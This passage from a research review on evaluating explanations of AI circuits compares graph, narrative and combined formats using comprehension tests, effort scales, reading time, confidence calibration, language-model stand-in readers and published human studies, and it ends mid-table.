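|---|---|---|
| **Predicting the AI's decision** | | |
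| Correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| Mental demand, from 1 to 5 | 2.79 | 2.94 |
| Participants who preferred it | 62% | 38% |
| **Judging the meals** | | |
| Correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Participants who preferred it | 37% | 63% |

The people who judged the meals preferred and trusted the lists of ingredients more, although the lists made them worse at noticing the AI's mistakes. Their ratings of how well they understood the recommendations did not differ between the two kinds of explanation, so those ratings did not reveal the problem either. In the first experiment, people had preferred the other kind. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that the lists took more thought, and that people who could do the task without them skipped that thinking and went along with the AI.

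The result about mistakes is probably based on few answers. The AI got six of the 24 questions in the first experiment wrong, three for each kind of explanation, and the second experiment used the same series of photographs. But Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and report the same main results.

They also interviewed 11 people who thought aloud while judging the meals. Eight preferred the similar meals, as did the people who had predicted the AI's decisions. Talking may have made them pay more attention to the explanations. Eleven people are too few to confirm this, but researchers should probably not pool results from readers who think aloud while studying a circuit with results from silent readers.

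Buçinca and colleagues criticize prediction tasks as much as ratings. Their criticism of prediction tasks is weaker when the aim is to measure comprehension, because someone can correctly judge the fat in a meal without understanding the AI at all, and predicting what the AI will do is a more direct test. But a prediction task can't show whether people would read the explanation if they didn't have to.

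Ratings remain popular. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) measured perceived understanding and perceived trust in 128 people who looked at visual explanations of AI systems, with and without an added explanation by a language model. Pairing visuals with text in this way is close to the combined format for a circuit. The added text raised ratings of understanding by 0.35 points (95% interval 0.27 to 0.43), and the effect hardly changes when the analysis includes only the 75 people with verified attention. But Chromik's online participants also gave ratings 0.42 points higher after receiving an explanation, and then got two-thirds of the questions wrong.

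A better design measures both self-reported and tested understanding in the same people. *Conversational Explanations* (2025) did so before and after each participant either discussed an explanation or spent a session reading, so it could check whether those who felt they had learned more actually had. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes an earlier comparison of three kinds of heat map, in which the best kind depended on whether it was judged by self-reports, tests of human understanding or automatic metrics.

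### Measuring mental effort

Readers can get the same score with two formats but put more effort into one of them. The simplest way to measure this effort is a single question that the educational psychologist Fred Paas introduced in 1992. Readers rate the mental effort they invested on a scale from 1 ("very, very low") to 9 ("very, very high"). The question takes a few seconds to answer, so researchers can ask it after the reading and again after each test question.

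The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) measures workload in more detail, with six scales from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland developed it at NASA for work such as flying aircraft and published it in 1988. In the full version, people also compare the scales in all 15 possible pairs and choose the one in each pair that contributed more to their workload. A scale's weight is the number of times they choose it. Many researchers skip this step and average the six ratings without weights.

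The two versions can give very different results. Suppose that a reader of the Dallas graph answers as follows:

| Scale | Rating | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 80 | 5 |
| Effort | 70 | 4 |
| Time pressure | 40 | 3 |
| Frustration | 45 | 2 |
| Performance | 30 | 1 |
| Physical demand | 5 | 0 |

The plain average is 45 and the weighted average is 61. About half of the difference comes from physical demand, which hardly matters for reading but still counts for a sixth of the plain average. The rest comes from the heavier weights on mental demand and effort. On the performance scale, readers rate how well they think they did, with higher numbers for doing worse, so a reader who wrongly believes they understood everything will appear to have had a lighter workload. For a short explanation, the Paas scale or the mental demand scale alone is easier to interpret.

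No effort scale can distinguish useful effort from wasted effort. One reader may rate their effort a 7 because they worked out what would happen without the *Texas* group, and another may give the same rating because they couldn't see where an arrow ended.

### Combining effort and score

Paas and Jeroen van Merriënboer proposed a formula in 1993 that combines effort and test score into one number, usually called efficiency:

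E = (z_score − z_effort) / √2

A z-value is a person's distance from the average of everyone in the study, measured in standard deviations, so it puts test scores and effort ratings on the same scale. E is positive for people who scored higher than their effort would suggest and negative for those who scored lower. Dividing by √2 makes E equal to a point's distance from the diagonal where the two z-values are equal, on a chart with effort along the bottom and score up the side. The division doesn't change which group has the higher E.

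Suppose half of a group read the Dallas graph and the other half read the narrative, and everyone then answers the four transfer questions, which are worth eight marks in total. In both invented studies below, the overall averages are 5 marks on the test and 6 on the Paas effort scale, each with a standard deviation of 2.

| Study and group | Marks | Effort | z_score | z_effort | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
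| First study, graph | 6 | 5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.71 |
| First study, narrative | 4 | 7 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.71 |
| Second study, graph | 6 | 7 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Second study, narrative | 4 | 5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

In the first study, readers of the graph scored higher with less effort, which is clear without the formula. In the second, they scored two marks higher but with more effort, and E is zero for both groups. Reporting only E would make the formats look equivalent, although an engineer who has to repair the model would want the graph, and someone who needs a rough idea of ten circuits in a morning might reasonably choose the narrative.

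The formula gives one standard deviation of effort the same weight as one standard deviation of score, and nothing about reading or learning justifies equal weights. If most people gave similar effort ratings, so that the standard deviation was 0.5 instead of 2, a half-point difference in effort would cancel out a two-mark difference in score. The z-values also depend on who else took part. Adding a third group with the combined format would change E for the first two, even though none of their readers had changed an answer. Values of E from different studies therefore can't be meaningfully compared.

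Researchers also have to decide which effort rating to use. Paas and van Merriënboer used the effort of answering the test, but many later studies have used the effort of learning. The two choices could favour different formats if, for example, a graph is hard to take in but then easy to reason with. It is safest to report score and effort separately, with E only as a supplement, if at all.

### What reading time can mean

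Reading time is harder to interpret than a rating, although it looks more objective. The Dallas narrative has 63 words, which take about 16 seconds to read at a typical speed of 240 words a minute. Someone who moves on after five seconds hasn't read it properly, but a reader who takes two minutes may have checked each sentence against the others, got stuck on "this group" or been interrupted.

The test score helps narrow down what a reading time means. A quick reader who scores well probably found the explanation easy or already knew the answers, while a slow reader who scores well was probably careful. A low score suggests confusion if the reader was slow, and that the reader gave up or never tried if they were quick. These interpretations are only likely, as a slow reader with a high score might also have been confused for a minute and then worked it out.

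In Chromik's study, the supervised participants explored the explanations for 9.8 minutes on average and the online participants for 3.8. The online participants' predictions were further from the model's, yet they were more confident in them. Their speed evidently didn't mean that they had found the explanations easy. But we can't say that spending less time made them do worse, because the two groups also came from different places and only one had a supervisor. To test the effect of time, researchers would have to randomly assign people to different time limits.

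Reading times are also hard to compare across formats. The combined format has more to read, so it should take longer even if every part is clear. A graph has no expected reading speed, so there is no basis for deciding that someone read it too fast. Researchers can at least record reading time and answering time separately, note when someone switches to another window, and report the median, which a single long interruption won't distort.

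### Why these measures are still worth collecting

Participants in an experiment read the explanation because they are paid to, but an engineer with a broken model and a deadline may look at a graph, decide it is too much work and try something else. If Buçinca and colleagues are right about why people relied on the AI, this happens even when the explanation is on the screen and only a few lines long. A format with excellent test scores may therefore be of little use outside the experiment, and effort ratings can give some warning of this. ELIA's users answered nearly every question correctly and described some of its displays as overwhelming only in interviews. A more direct measure is to make the explanation optional in part of the study and count how many people open it.

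Readers' confidence is worth measuring because they can look up what they know they haven't understood, but will act on a mistake they are certain about. Asking how confident they are in each answer works better than asking once about the whole explanation, since they have just tried to use what they know. *How causal information affects decisions* asked for confidence in each answer to health questions, some of which came with a causal diagram. On a question about diabetes, the odds of a correct answer were nearly six times as high for people who were very confident as for those who were somewhat confident, with or without the diagram. On a question about weight, the difference was in the same direction but could have been due to chance.

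Confidence has to be a percentage for researchers to compare it with accuracy. Chromik and colleagues used a five-point scale, as did Hong and Roth, and a 4 on such a scale does not correspond to any particular chance of being right. With percentages, average confidence minus the share of correct answers shows how overconfident a group is. Here are two more invented groups:

| | Graph readers | Narrative readers |
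|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 60% | 60% |
| Average confidence | 80% | 60% |
| Overconfidence | 20 points | 0 points |
| Average confidence when right | 90% | 60% |
| Average confidence when wrong | 65% | 60% |

The narrative readers judged their overall accuracy better than the graph readers did, since their average confidence matched it exactly. But they were no more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, so their confidence can't be used to tell which answers to check. The graph readers were overconfident overall but had some idea of which answers they had got wrong.

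## Language models as stand-in readers

All the tests described so far need people, who have to be recruited, screened and paid. A language model can answer hundreds of questions about an explanation within minutes, so many researchers now use models as readers. Some have a model check the labels on parts of a circuit, and others have it use an explanation to predict another model's answers. These results don't show how well people would do on the same tasks, though researchers often present them as evidence about explanations in general.

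### Scoring a description by simulation

Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the usual procedure in 2023 to check descriptions of single neurons. It takes four steps:

1. Researchers record how a component behaves on a set of texts, for example how strongly it responds to each word.
2. A language model called the explainer sees the texts and these values, and writes a description of the component.
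3. A second model, the simulator, sees the description and the texts without the values, and predicts the values.
4. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and true values.

Suppose the true values are a *Texas* group's effects on four possible next words, on a scale from −10 to 10. In this invented example, the simulator receives one of two descriptions:

| Next word | True effect | Predicted from "promotes places in Texas" | Predicted from "promotes state capitals" |
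|---|---|---|---|
| Austin | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Houston | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| Sacramento | −4 | 0 | 8 |
| Albany | −4 | 0 | 8 |
| **Correlation** | | **0.97** | **−0.37** |

The first description gets a high score although none of its four predictions is exactly right, since a high correlation doesn't require exact matches.

### Human and model labels for the capitals circuit

Arora and colleagues extend this procedure from single components to groups of nodes in an attribution graph. Their system, ADAG, describes each group in two ways. Input attributions show how much each word of the prompt contributed to the group's activation, and output contributions show how much the group promoted or suppressed each likely next word. The system writes several descriptions of each kind and keeps the highest-scoring one.

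To compare these descriptions with human ones, they used a circuit for the Dallas question in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta. People had already sorted its nodes into eight groups. An expert described each group from the same examples the explainer saw, and the simulator scored both sets of descriptions.

| Group | Inputs, human | Inputs, model | Outputs, human | Outputs, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
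| *Dallas* | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.95 |
| *state* | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.48 | 0.81 |
| *capital* | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| *location* | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| *Texas* | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| *say a capital* | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| *say a location* | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| *say Austin* | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Arora and colleagues conclude that the model's descriptions are about as good as the expert's for inputs (mean correlation 0.774, against 0.779 for the expert) and "vastly better" for outputs (0.812 against 0.648). But the comparison favours the model, because each of its scores is the best of 20 attempts, selected using the same simulator that did the scoring. For outputs, Claude Haiku 4.5 was both explainer and simulator, so it may also have worked better with its own style of description than with the expert's.

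These correlations score the labels, not people's understanding of them. A person might understand the expert's description of the *state* group even if the simulator predicts badly from it. The scores also cover each group separately, so they don't show whether anyone could follow the links between groups. When ADAG runs without human help, it divides the circuit into 64 groups, which may be too many for most people to take in even with accurate labels. Another model also merges the two descriptions of each group into a short summary for readers, so the scored text isn't quite the text on the finished graph.

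Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, used multiple-choice tests instead of correlations. They had GPT-5 mini sort the features in 15 graphs into groups, and compared these with groups people had made for the same graphs. In one test, a model was given the description of a group and ten features, and had to pick the one feature that belonged to the group. It was right 66.6% of the time for the human groups and 80.8% for automatic groups of similar size, compared with 10% for guessing. In the other test, it had to pick the five texts out of ten that activated the group's features, and the two kinds of group scored almost the same (81.8% and 81.7%). A model also wrote the descriptions of the human groups, so the tests compare ways of sorting features, and again no person had to understand the result.

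### Predicting answers from an explanation

Counterfactual simulation is closer to a comprehension test, because the reader model has to use the explanation to predict what another model will do. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested the explanations that 18 language models gave for their own answers. The questions, such as whether a patient had heart disease, came from seven datasets. For each question, the researchers found a real case that differed in at most two details. Five other models predicted the explaining model's answer to this second case, with and without the explanation, on 7,000 such pairs.

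Explanations raised accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, depending on which model had written them. Since a predictor that is already accurate has little room to improve, Mayne and colleagues also divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the normalised gain is 0.09 / 0.30 = 0.3, so the explanation removed 30% of the errors. The 18 models' explanations removed between 11% and 36.5%. However, the measure becomes unstable when starting accuracy is close to 100%. With 100 questions and a starting accuracy of 95%, one more correct answer gives a normalised gain of 0.2.

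About 6% to 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. The explanations came from the models whose answers were being predicted, so many of these failures may have occurred because the explanation was false, rather than because the predictors misread it. Because the study had no human participants, it can't show whether people would have been misled too.

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* uses a model to compare explanation formats. GPT-5 mini predicted how three small open models would answer 1,204 follow-up questions about Wikipedia passages. Some explanations named the sentence that had most influenced the original answer, some named the most influential words, and some named both. For Llama 3 8B, naming the sentence raised the share of exactly correct predictions by 16.9 points, naming the words lowered it by 0.3, and naming both raised it by 8.9, about half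 the gain from the sentence alone. When another model rewrote the selected evidence as more fluent prose, the gain was 1.7 points.

A second method gave different results from GPT-5 mini's, so it is uncertain whether a combined explanation can be worse than the better of its two parts, or whether fluent prose adds little. The researchers trained a small model to imitate the answers of each original model, with or without its explanations, and checked which explanations improved the imitation. For the explanations that named sentences or words, agreement with GPT-5 mini's ranking was weak or even negative. If two kinds of artificial reader disagree about which format is better, at least one of them must be a poor guide to which format works better for people.

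### Do models make the same mistakes as people?

Hong and Roth also gave the yes/no questions from their human study to two models. Explanations raised accuracy by about 30 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 15 for GPT-4.1, but by only 2 points for people.

Part of this difference comes from the scoring. People had to guess every time, whereas the models could decline to answer and were marked wrong if they did. In one test, GPT-3.5 Turbo predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions that GPT-4 had written. With GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning as the explanation, overall accuracy rose from 47.6% to 80.7%, but the share of questions attempted also rose, from 56.6% to 91.4%. If GPT-3.5 Turbo had guessed the remaining answers by coin flip, accuracy would have risen from about 69% to 85%, roughly half the original gain.

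Even so, people did much worse on this kind of question, with 46% correct before the explanation and 47% after. The instructions may explain some of that, since they told the model to write follow-up questions whose answers it could confidently guess. Such questions may also be easy for another model but hard for a person.

A good stand-in would make the mistakes that people make. This table shows, for predictions made with the explanation, how often people were right and how often each model gave the same answer as they did:

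| Kind of follow-up question | People correct | GPT-3.5 Turbo agrees with people | GPT-4.1 agrees with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing a quantity | 84% | 74% | 52% |
| Adding context | 82% | 82% | 48% |
| Replacing a term with a related one | 80% | 74% | 48% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 47% | 44% | 54% |
| Reversing an assumption | 40% | 30% | 60% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo agreed with people mostly where people were right. When an edit reversed an assumption, people were wrong 60% of the time, and the model usually gave the opposite answer to theirs. We would expect this from a reader that is often correct but doesn't make the same errors as people.

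GPT-4.1 agreed with people more than GPT-3.5 Turbo did on the reversed assumptions but less on the easy edits. Its average agreement across all seven kinds of question was 57%, compared with 59% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Random guessing would give 50%. A model that was right on 80% of the questions would agree with these participants, who were right on 63.4%, about 58% of the time even if their errors were unrelated (0.634 × 0.8 + 0.366 × 0.2 = 0.58). The percentages for individual kinds of question are rough because each is based on 100 human answers, but these results don't suggest that the more capable model is a better substitute for people.

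### A model of how people use explanations

Another approach is to build a program that imitates human limits. Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, did this for two kinds of explanation of a simple classifier. "Rules" were a decision tree, with steps such as "if alcohol is above 11, go right". "Weights" were numbers to multiply by each property of a wine or mushroom before adding up the results.

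The researchers asked 24 students to think aloud while using the explanations. Some multiplied the numbers roughly, others only noticed which properties were high or low, and others followed the tree branch by branch. In a larger study, 340 people each predicted the classifier's output 40 times, sometimes with the explanation in view and sometimes without it. People with the rules got 74.8% right for wines when they could see the tree and 63.9% when they couldn't, compared with 78.7% and 63.9% for mushrooms. People with the weights did about equally well either way, so the rules were apparently harder to remember.

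The program, CoXAM, uses a standard theory of memory to reproduce such differences. Each piece of an explanation has an activation, which decides whether the simulated reader can recall it:

activation = ln(Σ t^(−0.5)) − mismatches + random noise

Here t is the time since each occasion the reader used that piece, and mismatches is the number of ways it differs from what the reader is looking for. Suppose someone last saw "*Dallas* activates *Texas*" 60 seconds ago. Leaving out the noise, its activation is ln(0.129) = −2.05. If they also saw it 10 seconds ago, its activation is ln(0.129 + 0.316) = −0.81, so they are more likely to remember it. By this formula, a combined explanation should help recall simply because readers meet each idea unit twice.

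CoXAM chooses a reasoning strategy by weighing its chance of success against the time it takes. A simulated reader who values time highly will consider fewer properties and make more mistakes. Across conditions, the program's accuracy correlated with people's at 0.91 for predicting outputs and 0.72 for changing one property to get a different output. But the researchers had tuned it to each participant's answers, so these figures measure how well it reproduces known behaviour, not how well it would predict the results of a new study.

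CoXAM can't yet compare a graph with a narrative, because the researchers convert each explanation into separate facts before the program receives it. Both versions of the Dallas circuit would become the same nine idea units. CoXAM's "hybrid" condition also differs from the combined format, because participants saw only the rules or only the weights on each trial. Bin Rawshan and colleagues recommend the program for forming hypotheses before a user study, which they still consider essential.

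### From a model's score to a person's understanding

When we infer from a model's score that people will understand an explanation, we assume that the model and people use the explanation in roughly the same way. There are at least three reasons to doubt this for circuit explanations.

**Prior knowledge.** A language model can name the state capitals at least as well as most people can, and Poché and colleagues found that model readers tend to predict the correct answer instead of using the explanation. A recent model may also have been trained on the original paper about the Dallas circuit, which is public. Limpijankit and colleagues suggest that counterfactual simulation suits tasks that require a skill, such as summarising, better than tasks that require knowledge, and the Dallas prompt clearly requires knowledge.

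An explanation can also improve a model's predictions for reasons unrelated to the system it explains. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Llama's step-by-step reasoning improved predictions of Llama's own answers by 24.0 points and of other models' answers by an average of 18.2. About three-quarters of the benefit apparently came from information about the passage rather than about Llama.

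A model that receives the nine idea units with a question can refer to all of them while it answers, as in an open-book test. Removing the explanation from its input doesn't reproduce a closed-book test, because the model then has none of the units, whereas a person who has read the explanation remembers some and forgets others. A format that is easy to consult but hard to remember, like the decision trees, could therefore look better with a model than with people.

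When an explanation includes a graph of a circuit, researchers could give it to the model as an image or as a list of edges such as "*Dallas* → *Texas*". An edge list removes the layout, which might help or confuse a person, so the test compares two kinds of text. With an image, the model might overlook an arrow that any person would see, or notice one that most people would miss in a crowded diagram. None of the studies in this section gave a model reader a drawing of a circuit, so they don't show how similar its errors would be to a person's.

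Bin Rawshan and colleagues add that a language model may imitate people's behaviour without having separate parts for memory or effort that researchers could adjust. Telling the model to act like a tired reader with a poor memory might produce plausible mistakes, but researchers would have to compare these with real readers' mistakes before relying on them.

### Checking that each format contains the answers

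Before recruiting anyone, researchers need to check that every question can be answered from every format, and a model reader is useful for this more limited purpose. They can give the model each question with no explanation, with the narrative, and with an edge list copied from the finished graph, then mark its answers against the key.

| No explanation | Narrative | Edge list | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
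| Wrong | Right | Right | Keep the question, since both formats seem to contain the answer |
| Right | Right | Right | Check whether people can also answer it without the circuit |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Look for information that the graph lacks |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Check the question, the key and both formats |

This check would find a flaw in the Dallas example. According to the narrative, the *state* features activate the *Texas* group "to a lesser extent" than the *Dallas* features do. If all nine arrows in the graph have the same thickness, readers of the graph can't know this. A question about which group contributes more would then unfairly favor readers of the narrative, however well the others understood the graph.

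A model's correct answers are more informative than its wrong ones. If a model can answer a question only when it has the explanation, the explanation probably contains the information, although a person may still struggle to find it. If the model fails, the format may lack the information, or the model may have reasoned badly. Asking several models more than once helps to tell these cases apart, but a person should read every explanation on which they fail. Someone also has to compare the edge list with the drawing, because an arrow hidden behind a box in the drawing will still appear in the list.

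Researchers can change the explanation to check that the model isn't relying on what it already knows. For example, they could remove the shortcut from *Dallas* to *say Austin* and ask what still supports *say Austin* when the *Texas* group is off. The only correct answer is then *say a capital*. A model that also names *Dallas* is using something other than the explanation it received, so its correct answers to the original version aren't evidence that the format contained those answers.

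## Studies that compare graphs with text

No published experiment appears to have shown people the same neural-network circuit as a graph, as a narrative and as both, and then tested their understanding. Circuit researchers usually compare explanations without testing readers. Arora and colleagues score their descriptions with a simulator model, and *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) compares human-made and automatic groupings of the Dallas features by making swaps inside the model, with each of 49 other states as the source and Dallas as the target. Cost is probably one reason for the lack of reader tests. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability, recommends asking people to predict a model's behaviour or propose fixes for its errors, but notes that human studies are usually expensive.

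In the closest human studies, participants read explanations of book recommendations, of a language model's written reasoning, or of scientific topics such as plate tectonics. None of these explanations describes a circuit, and a model's written reasoning may not match its computation, so the studies can't establish which circuit format is best. They are more useful for showing how much the best format depends on what the researchers measured.

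### Agreement with statements about a recommendation

*Evaluating graph-based explanations for AI-based recommender systems* (Delarue, Bertrand and Viard, 2024) reports that people had better "objective understanding" with text than with a graph. The 66 participants came from a university, its affiliated laboratories and a Reddit forum. Each picked a favourite from five sets of ten books, and a recommender system suggested one more book. Participants then saw the reason for the suggestion in three formats, in random order.

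The text was a single sentence, and the reason it gave was that the book was similar to three others in the participant's reading history. The graph showed books as circles, coloured by characteristics such as genre. Lines connected books with readers in common, and thicker lines meant more shared readers. The last format was a chart made with SHAP, a method that estimates how much each characteristic contributed to a prediction.

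After each format, participants rated their agreement with the same statements from 1 to 5. The score for objective understanding was the average rating of these three, slightly shortened here:

- The system recommended this book because it is similar to the books I chose.
- Sharing preferences with other readers counted only a little.
- The system recommended this book because it is popular with other readers.

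Text scored higher than the graph (p = .046), and neither differed significantly from SHAP. But the statement about similarity repeats the text explanation, including the phrase "because it is similar", so people could agree with it just because they had recently read it. The graph's lines show how many readers the books have in common, which gave people a reason to disagree with the statement about shared preferences. Someone who read those lines correctly might well conclude that other readers counted a lot, and saying so would lower their score.

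The measure therefore records what people believed about the recommender, and the two formats suggested different beliefs. A test of the Dallas circuit would have the same flaw if people had to say whether they agreed that "the *capital* features activate a group that promotes the names of capitals". That sentence comes from the narrative, and readers of the graph have never seen it.

Participants tended to prefer the graph, however. When they ranked the formats at the end, they placed it first 29 times, second 24 times and last 13 times. Their ratings of how well they understood the recommendation did not differ significantly between formats (p = .104). In their discussion, Delarue and colleagues write that people also found the text significantly more usable than the graph, but their results show this only for the participants who knew most about AI. The difference was not significant across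 all participants (p = .418).

Showing every participant all three formats makes sense for a ranking but is a poor way to test comprehension, because a participant who read the text first already knew about the similarity to earlier books when they saw the graph. Randomizing the order spreads this effect across the formats but doesn't remove it, and the effect probably makes the formats look more alike than they are.

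### Accepting or rejecting an AI's reasoning

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *GRAPHIONALE*, matched the content of their graph and text much more closely. They had a language model set out the reasoning for an answer as an argument map, a diagram that shows which statements support or oppose which conclusions. They then made both the graph and the text from this map. The text had headings and bullet points, like a typical chatbot answer.

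Each of the 204 participants saw only one format and only one kind of puzzle. In the verbal puzzles, participants had to work out things like when someone could have gone to the park, given what that person did at other times. In the visual puzzles, they had to find the pattern in a grid of shapes. For each of the 15 puzzles, participants gave an answer, read the AI's reasoning and then gave a final answer. On five of the puzzles, the reasoning supported a wrong answer.

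The aim was to measure trust calibration, which means relying on the AI when it is right and not when it is wrong. Suppose the AI gets 10 of 15 puzzles right, and someone's final answers agree with it on 8 of those 10 and on 2 of the 5 it gets wrong. Their over-trust is the share of wrong answers they accepted, 2/5 (40%), and their under-trust is the share of right answers they rejected, 2/10 (20%). Their appropriate trust is (8 + 3)/15 (73%), because they accepted eight right answers and rejected three wrong ones. If they replaced two of those three with the right answer, their error correction is 2/5 (40%).

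The table shows how much higher or lower each measure was with the graph than with the text, in percentage points:

| Measure | What it counts | Verbal puzzles | Visual puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriate trust | Right answers accepted and wrong ones rejected, out of all puzzles | No clear difference | −16.5 |
| Over-trust | Wrong answers accepted, out of all wrong ones | −14.4 | No clear difference |
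| Under-trust | Right answers rejected, out of all right ones | No clear difference | +18.6 |
| Error correction | Wrong answers replaced with the right one, out of all wrong ones | +12.7 | −23.3 |

The graph helped with verbal puzzles and did harm with visual ones. The benefit came from the hard verbal puzzles, where over-trust was 19.9 percentage points lower. Each participant saw four hard puzzles with wrong reasoning, so participants accepted about 0.8 fewer wrong answers each. An exploratory analysis suggests that the benefit went mainly to people who enjoy effortful thinking.

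Participants' ratings followed the opposite pattern. On verbal puzzles, those with the graph were less satisfied and found it less usable. On visual puzzles, they were more satisfied, more engaged and more likely to call the reasoning helpful. They reported a higher workload with the graph on both kinds of puzzle. Wang and colleagues describe this as a difference between the format that works better and the one people prefer, but each participant saw and rated only one format, so nobody chose between the two.

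Wang and colleagues think the graph suits verbal puzzles because each box can hold one step of the argument and each line one dependency. For a visual puzzle, people have to translate shapes into words and then check the words against the picture. A circuit like the Dallas one also consists of named parts and the effects between them, so the verbal result seems closer to our case. The analogy is imperfect, though, because a participant who has already solved a puzzle can reject the AI's answer without understanding its reasoning, while nobody can independently work out what is inside Claude 3.5 Haiku.

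The text showed everything at once, but the boxes in the graph showed shortened statements, and people had to move the mouse over a box to read the full statement. They could also expand and collapse the graph's branches. Matching the content therefore didn't ensure that both groups read the same content.

### Questions about the reasoning itself

Parulekar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Consensus*, asked questions that come closer to a comprehension test. Their system collects 12 attempts at a problem by four language models, merges the steps that mean the same thing, and draws the best-supported route to each of two competing answers. Eighteen graduate students each studied six problems, two in each of three formats:

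- the graph, with the number of attempts that contained each step
- all 12 attempts in full, with a count of the votes for each answer
- a transcript of a debate between the models

The students answered two multiple-choice questions about each problem. In the first, they had to pick the main point that most of the attempts relied on. The wrong options were a point from the opposing side, a minor point and a point that no attempt contained. In the second, they had to identify where the attempts that disagreed began to differ. The options included a step that both sides shared and "Nobody disagreed". Knowing the right answer to the problem isn't enough to answer these questions.

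The people who wrote the answer keys had seen the attempts and the debates but not the graphs. This was sensible, because someone looking at a graph might take whatever stands out in it to be the main point. If the keys were biased towards any format, it was probably the attempts or the debates.

| | Graph | Attempts and votes | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 82% | 82% | 79% |
| Median time per problem | 3.4 minutes | 5.1 minutes | 4.4 minutes |
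| Median effort, from 1 to 5 | 2.5 | 4 | 3 |

None of the differences in correct answers was significant. Each format received 72 answers (18 students, two problems, two questions), so the gap between 82% and 79% is two answers. With so few answers, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of ten percentage points. The students rated the graph as taking less effort than the attempts and votes (p = .015). They also tended to finish sooner with the graph, but this difference could have been due to chance (p = .06). Fourteen of the 18 said they would prefer the graph in future.

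It isn't clear whether the graph itself made the reasoning easier to follow, because it also left most of the reasoning out. Students with the graph saw two selected routes and none of the original attempts, while those given the full attempts had to read all 12. A few paragraphs describing the same two routes might have saved as much time. The study shows that this summary was easier to use than the raw material, with no clear sign that readers understood less, but it doesn't separate the effect of drawing the routes from the effect of summarising the attempts.

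### Finding a planted error

Another way to test readers is to plant one false step in an explanation and ask them to find it. The researchers know where the error is, so they can score answers without judging the wording. They usually record whether the reader noticed an error and whether they named the right step. They also need to include some explanations without errors, to tell readers who understand from readers who are suspicious of everything.

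Readers can check each step in arithmetic by redoing the calculation, but they can't do this with a circuit. Suppose the Dallas explanation wrongly stated that the *Dallas* group activates *say a capital* instead of *say Austin*. A reader couldn't detect the error from the sentence or the arrow, so the question has to supply evidence, such as the finding that suppressing *Dallas* eliminates the activity of *Texas* but has little effect on *say a capital*. The reader can then look for the link that doesn't fit the evidence. Alternatively, readers could study the correct explanation first and then look for the error in an altered copy, but that mainly tests whether they remember the original.

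In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) used errors of this kind in solutions to school mathematics problems. Each of the 125 undergraduates checked ten solutions, all in the same format and each four to seven steps long. One solution was correct, and each of the other nine contained a different type of error, such as a miscalculation or a missing step.

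| Format | Judged the solution correctly | Found the false step | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Interactive code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

The first column of results is hard to interpret because nine in ten solutions were wrong. A student who clicked "incorrect" every time without reading would score 90%, more than any group's average. Finding the false step is a much better measure because a student who guessed would rarely be right.

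### Separating the graph from the buttons

The 19-point gap between the graph (85.2%) and the plain text (66.1%) may not be due to the graph alone, because the two differed in several other ways. All the interactive formats, including the graph, put the problem and the solution side by side, summarised the important numbers, gave each variable its own colour and had buttons for moving through the solution.

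The interactive text had these features too, and its readers found 79.3% of the false steps, so about 13 of the 19 points appeared without any graph. The remaining six points are the gap between interactive text and the interactive graph, which may not reflect a real difference. On the other measure, judging whether the solution was correct, Zhou and colleagues found no significant differences among the three interactive formats.

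Even those six points can't be attributed to the graph alone, because it had supporting text beneath it, which makes it a combined format in this report's terms. Every graph came with both text and the buttons, so the experiment can't show how a printed attribution graph would compare with a printed narrative. It does suggest that colour, layout and control over the pace could easily matter more than the choice between a graph and text.

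The differences in response time are even less certain. No two formats differed significantly, although the paper's abstract reports that interactive formats led to faster responses. The paper gives the same test statistic (H = 13.12, p = 0.004) for judging solutions, finding errors and response time. Three different outcomes are very unlikely to produce the same value, so at least some of these figures are probably copying mistakes. The separate comparisons between plain text and each interactive format have their own values and are more informative.

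### Errors in six kinds of text

Text can also take different formats. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) compared six ways of writing out a language model's reasoning, none of them a graph. They used only problems that the model had answered correctly in all six formats, then planted errors in some of the solutions. In the error-finding task, each of the 50 participants saw one problem in all six formats, some with an error and some without.

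| Format | What the reader sees | False alarms | Found the false step | Preferred overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard I/O | A direct answer | 12.5% | 60.0% | 6% |
| Zero-shot CoT | Reasoning step by step | 7.7% | 95.5% | 22% |
| CoT-SC | The reasoning behind the most common answer, with a score for agreement | 12.5% | 73.2% | 0% |
| Plan-and-Solve | A plan, then the steps that carry it out | 19.2% | 57.1% | 26% |
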